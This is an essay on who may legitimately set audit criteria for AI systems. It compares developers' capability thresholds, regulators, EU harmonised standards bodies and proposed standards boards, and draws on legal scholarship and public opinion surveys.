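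The attorney general's office, the only body that could enforce the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and apparently no public enforcement action has followed. The Midas Project could build its case because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's safety report, but the group had no right to see internal records or take the claim to court itself.

Critics went to the press again after the Hugging Face attack. In July, the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. The Midas Project's founder thought "a plain reading" supported the same conclusion. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, but Astra had no part in the attack. No outside body was responsible for deciding whether the critics were right.

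### Testing the case for free revision

Developers argue that they need to be free to correct their first thresholds because they wrote them before anyone knew how to measure dangerous abilities. The record supports this for several thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that reaching its original self-copying threshold would not justify stronger safeguards. In July 2026, after writing three versions of its research threshold in five months, it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Being free to revise also let Anthropic add thresholds in 2024 and 2025 without waiting for a legislature.

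The most important loosening happened for reasons other than better measurement. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition, and it excluded insiders based on a judgement about how attackers would behave. OpenAI moved persuasion elsewhere to narrow its framework. Measurement also improved unevenly. In 2024 Anthropic removed a rule that required a sixfold safety margin between tested models and dangerous ones, because the science could not support so precise a figure, but the research threshold gained numbers over the same period.

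An imperfect threshold can also be worth keeping. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements because the model might have met the company's Critical definition, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Even if a revision improves a rule, it may not need to take effect immediately. Urgency is a good reason to tighten a rule overnight, but rarely a good reason to loosen one.

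### Knowing, disputing and changing a developer's criterion

Outsiders can learn the wording of a developer's thresholds more easily than how the company applies them. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with a changelog. But the notice that it had met its research threshold appeared in an investor filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

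People inside a company can most easily dispute how it applied its threshold. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer if they prefer, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. The company also commissions a yearly outside review of its procedures only. Reviewers of its risk reports have more scope and can publish disagreements and criticise redactions. METR did so when it found that the public version of the August report understated how much progress had sped up. Anthropic selects these reviewers with the trustees' approval. Everyone else has to rely on published documents, journalists and a state attorney general, who is not required to reply.

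Outsiders have no vote on a developer's thresholds, but they can persuade the company with a good argument. After the February rewrite, readers pointed out that Anthropic's research threshold could be read in two ways. Anthropic agreed and corrected the text 37 days later. It did not restore its pledge to pause, but it added a sentence confirming that it may pause whenever it sees fit.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safeguards, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive said no incident had prompted the decision. No outsider could have required the delay under the company's policy, and Anthropic could have cancelled it without changing the policy's text.

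## Who may legitimately set audit criteria

Whether a criterion is good is a separate question from whether its author had the right to set it. Anthropic might choose a safer threshold for biological weapons than any legislature would, and the people exposed to the danger could still question its right to do so. Congress clearly has the right to pass civil-rights laws, but it left the term "business necessity" undefined, and many cases depend on what that term means.

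### Source, procedure and result

A body has legitimacy if other people have good reason to accept its right to decide. Source (who authorised the body), procedure (whose views it heard) and result (whether the audit criterion it sets is exact enough to apply and adequate to the risk) all bear on that right.

A criterion can do well on one test of legitimacy, such as its source, and badly on another, such as its procedure or result. Suppose an elected city council requires hiring tools to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The source is strong, but the procedure is weak if the council heard only from software vendors. The result is poor if employers can reach 0.8 by inviting more women to interviews for jobs they have already filled.

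Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects to accounts of AI governance that treat safety audits, benchmarks or risk scores as a clear sign that a system is acceptable. A passed audit is evidence only about the result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades legitimacy on a four-step scale. An arrangement is strong if a legislature authorised it after open debate, and strained if it delegates decisions to undemocratic bodies or relies on secret criteria. It fails if private actors exercise something like government power without answering to the people affected. A purely voluntary safety framework would arguably fail on that scale. A framework that California's SB 53 makes enforceable would probably count as strained, because the legislature authorised it but left the thresholds to the company.

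| Who sets the criterion | Source | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and courts | Voters, directly or through appointments | Hearings, lobbying and lawsuits | Lasts, but often leaves key words undefined |
| Regulators | A statute | Public comment, when the law requires it | Can be exact, but varies widely |
| Standards bodies | Their members, sometimes at a government's request | Committees, mostly from industry | Detailed, but slow |
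| The audited company | Its owners | Its staff and the experts it invites | Quick to update, but can be lax |

### How employers shaped nondiscrimination law

Legislatures and courts have the strongest formal claim to set audit criteria, but employers have helped decide what the law means in practice. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman and four colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had structures such as grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-discrimination policies.

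Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for the way law partly comes from the organisations it regulates. A statute forbids discrimination without specifying what employers must do. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend a procedure, and so many employers adopt it that it comes to look like responsible practice. Judges then accept it as evidence of compliance. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, which in practice usually means having a policy and a complaints procedure.

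The study applies less directly to disparate-impact claims. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the claim depended on something a court could not observe about the employer, such as its motives. A disparate-impact claim starts with selection rates, which anyone with the records can calculate, so a well-written policy is a weaker defense. But judges have more room to defer at later steps. If most vendors adopted the same yearly bias test, a judge might come to treat that test as what a careful employer does.

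Edelman's finding weakens the contrast between criteria that the law imposes and criteria that companies write. The remaining difference is that a company's practice needs a judge to accept it in a public ruling, after hearing a plaintiff argue against it, while a developer adopts a capability threshold without facing an opponent.

### Regulators and the choice of a number

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define how much AI risk is acceptable. Regulators get their powers from a legislature, and they can hire specialists, demand evidence and consult the public on technical questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consulted the public in the 1980s before adopting a safety goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident. However, regulators do not always consult the public, as the recent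 federal retreat from disparate impact showed.

Regulators with equally good authority set very different risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that various industries and countries set on the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The highest was one in a million a year, 100,000 times the lowest, which was one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and few worked out systematically how to weigh the harms against the benefits.

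Some of that spread is reasonable, since a country may tolerate more danger from an industry it depends on. But because of the spread, an AI regulator could not simply look up the right figure. A regulator's advantage over a developer is that people can find out who chose the figure, read the reasons and press for a different one.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, which include software that helps choose job applicants or assess borrowers. The European Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn those duties into technical specifications called harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard has met the corresponding duty.

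The Commission has published the first such reference under the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law-firm briefing. The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers a company's quality management system, and the presumption applies only to the article that requires such a system. A vendor of the résumé screener could follow the standard without learning how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

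JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the committee as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Of the 143 members the group identified, 55% came from companies or consultancies, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%, or about 13 people. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also finds that the vast majority of participants in this work represent the AI industry.

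The mix of people who set audit criteria matters more for some questions than for others. Engineers are well placed to specify how a company should record its training data. But how much worse a tool may treat one group than another is a political question, and technical training does not qualify anyone to answer it for everyone else.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about the development of EU standards for AI, following a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the group had objected that the Commission did not require CEN and CENELEC to publish who sits on JTC 21 and whose interests they represent. It also objected that the minutes were secret and the membership unbalanced.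 The complaint bears directly on the IAASB's test for established criteria, which requires a transparent due process.

In replies to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) called inclusiveness a priority and said that its officials were following the drafting much more closely than usual. EU law also requires standards bodies to encourage consumer, environmental and social groups to take part, and it allows a member state or the European Parliament to object formally to a finished standard. These measures only partly solve the problem, because charities can rarely spare an expert for years of committee meetings and large software companies can send several.

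Standards bodies also sell their standards, so a rejected applicant might have to pay to read the rule that a recruiter followed. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and that ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, responded with a legal challenge. In 1958 the same court limited how much discretion European institutions may hand to outside bodies. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) suggests that the Act could draw attention to the constitutional question of whether harmonised standards exceed that limit.

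The European system is weaker on source and procedure than its place in the law suggests. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reaches a similar view and adds that its standards may also fail to respond to the interests of the people they affect. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for hiring and lending systems to December 2027 partly because the standards were not ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

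The Advisory Forum, another body under the same Act, is more evenly balanced. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). However, the Forum's role is advisory, and CEN and CENELEC still write the standards.

### A permanent board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that writing fixed audit standards is harmful because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. Their example is ChatGPT, which by the end of 2023 ran on a newer model and could handle images. They think a standard suited to the original product would have been completely insufficient by then.

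One proposal is a permanent board modelled on the boards that set accounting rules. It would update audit methods, interpret them for new cases and run working groups for fields such as medicine. Companies, auditors, regulators and the public would take part. The board would issue guidance, and governments could decide whether to make any of it compulsory. Its guidance would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, with some minimum rules.

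The proposal does well on procedure and on keeping criteria current, but it leaves open who would authorise the board. In American accounting, that authority comes from Congress, which gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over the accounts of listed companies. The commission recognises the rules of the private Financial Accounting Standards Board. An AI board without a similar link to a legislature would depend on the consent of the companies it judged.

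Even an authorised board comes under pressure. In 1993 the accounting board proposed that companies should count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies protested, the Senate passed a resolution against the proposal, and the board settled for disclosure in a footnote. It did not require companies to count the options as an expense until 2004, after a wave of accounting scandals. Manheim and colleagues concede that the board they propose would not by itself prevent industry from capturing the process, though they think working openly would make a lack of progress easier to see.

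### A vendor that writes its own limit

Manheim and colleagues call it unacceptable for a business to set the standards used to audit it. Suppose the vendor of the résumé screener publishes its own bias limit, an impact ratio of at least 0.5, and an independent auditor measures 0.6 and reports a pass. The report is accurate, but the women the screener rejected had no part in choosing the limit, and the vendor may have picked it because the tool could meet it.

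Suppose the vendor had instead chosen a limit of 0.9, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule, and the auditor measured 0.92. Applicants would have much less to complain about, but they couldn't stop the vendor from lowering its limit to 0.7 next spring. The stricter limit improves the result without strengthening the vendor's authority to set the criterion.

If a vendor sets the limit for its own tool, next year's applicants depend on its goodwill, which a new owner or a bad quarter could change. This is a problem even though most people applying this year care about how the tool treats them, not about who wrote its limit.

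Numerical limits also have a drawback, whoever sets them. Manheim and colleagues warn that a cap on bias tends to become a target, because a company that pays to reduce bias has a reason to stop once it meets the cap. In the thought experiment, if the vendor's tool scored 0.97 and keeping it there cost money, the limit of 0.9 would give the vendor no reason to pay.

### The argument for public criteria

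The case for leaving these decisions to public institutions has three premises:

1. People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable.
2. A company's own threshold decides that question for them.
3. Public law-making gives them a say.

If all three hold, public institutions should set the criteria, at least the part that fixes how much risk is acceptable.

The claim to a say cannot amount to a veto, because every driver puts strangers at some risk, and nobody could drive if each stranger had a veto. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Supporters of public criteria can accept this, because they want a say in the rules rather than over each journey, and public bodies already set speed limits and driving tests. Hansson's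 condition also requires someone to judge whether the system is fair, and a company that profits from the risk is badly placed to do so.

Unless a government finds a company's threshold lax and passes a stricter law, the company's decision to release a model determines the extra risk that everyone else runs. This is true even though, as a developer might object, the threshold determines only when the company adds safeguards, and criminals choose whether to attack. Koessler and colleagues similarly note that a company that releases a model might be accepting, for example, a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will obtain a biological weapon, whether or not it has ever written the figure down.

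The easiest premise to attack is that law-making gives people a say. Lobbying narrowed New York City's hiring law and weakened the state's law on frontier models. People at risk may also live elsewhere, since a pathogen or a computer worm can cross any border, and voters in Illinois cannot speak for someone in Lagos. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that giving a vote to everyone affected would mean giving almost everyone a vote on almost everything.

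Supporters of publicly set criteria can reply that people who lose in one public forum can try another, as defenders of disparate impact did when they went to Congress after *Wards Cove*. Nobody can appeal a developer's threshold in that way. The Illinois legislature is not accountable to someone in Lagos, but neither is a company in San Francisco, and governments can at least sign treaties.

### The argument for developers' criteria

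The opposing argument starts from what an audit needs:

1. A criterion must be measurable and current.
2. Developers know most about their models.
3. A written standard that someone can check is better than none.

On this view, developers should write the criteria until someone else can do it as well.

Auditors need measurable criteria more than courts do, because an auditor lacks a judge's authority to settle what a phrase like "reasonable care" means in a given case. A lawyer might still deny that a criterion has to be measurable, since courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations and the phrase stays current because judges apply it to new facts. But courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, while an audit of a dangerous capability is meant to happen before any harm occurs.

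A law that specifies a measurement has the opposite problem, because the measurement can become outdated. Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had required special safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on a very hard mathematics test. That month the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the strongest models from one another.

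In about fourteen months, the limit would have gone from affecting no models to affecting the strongest ones, whether or not they were dangerous. The law might also have locked in the test's errors. Epoch's corrected set, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Congress took two years to respond to *Wards Cove*, so a legislature could not be expected to keep up.

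The example counts against writing a test score into a statute, but not against public criteria in general. A legislature can state the aim and let a regulator update the measurement. The AI Act does this with its compute threshold, which the Commission can amend without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. A developer's fixed test would also have become outdated, but a developer can more easily replace it within weeks.

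Developers know most about what their models can do and how people use them, but less about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence on society's weak points and on the numbers, abilities and motives of malicious actors, all of which affect the risk. A developer could fairly answer that a regulator cannot interpret that intelligence without the developer's test results. Both can therefore help measure the risk. But knowing a model well does not help anyone decide how much danger other people should accept, and companies have a strong incentive to find their own risks acceptable once they have seen the estimates.

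A checkable standard may also be worse than none if readers treat passing it as proof of safety, or if lawmakers decline to regulate a subject because industry appears to have dealt with it. Manheim and colleagues suspect that some voluntary schemes are meant to keep lawmakers away, calling them "nearly explicit attempts to preempt regulation". Edelman's work suggests that courts may also accept such a scheme as compliance without asking whether it works.

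With safety frameworks, though, the written standards came before the laws. California, New York and Illinois could penalise developers for breaking their promises because developers had already begun to write them down. A weak standard is therefore a useful starting point, provided that people outside the company can still replace it with a stronger one.

### What level of risk the public accepts

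Surveys can show whether a company's choices match what the people at risk would tolerate, though they don't give anyone the authority to set criteria. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

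The headline figure of 4,000 is much less certain than the survey answers because it depends on expert forecasts of events that have never happened. Noetel compares the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 300 people each, that would be some 550,000 deaths a year, or roughly 3,700 times the 150 or so he gives for commercial flights. Noetel also uses the survey to argue for regulation. The answers about trade-offs are more useful, because they suggest that most people would reject a 5% risk and that opinion would be divided on a 1% risk. A regulator could use those answers to rule out some limits but not to derive the correct one.

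In another survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62% of 1,007 likely US voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Democrats and Republicans differed by only six points, 67% to 61%. The institute drew its sample from opt-in online panels, so the overall margin may not hold exactly for all voters.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a different method and found a much weaker preference for putting government in charge. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between two invented regulatory proposals at a time. Each proposal favoured safety or innovation, put government or technology companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Favouring safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while putting government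 in charge raised it by only about 3.

People preferred government regulation in China, Germany, Britain and the United States, but not in India or South Africa, and Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. Across all seven countries, people favoured government regulation of AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference about who should regulate it in the workplace, the area closest to bias audits. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily where firms are the main users. The case for public criteria for hiring tools therefore rests more on applicants' rights than on popular demand.

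People may also hold these views without acting on them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2% were in both groups. A legislator who ignored AI would lose few votes, so the companies and campaign groups that follow it closely have more influence over what the law requires.
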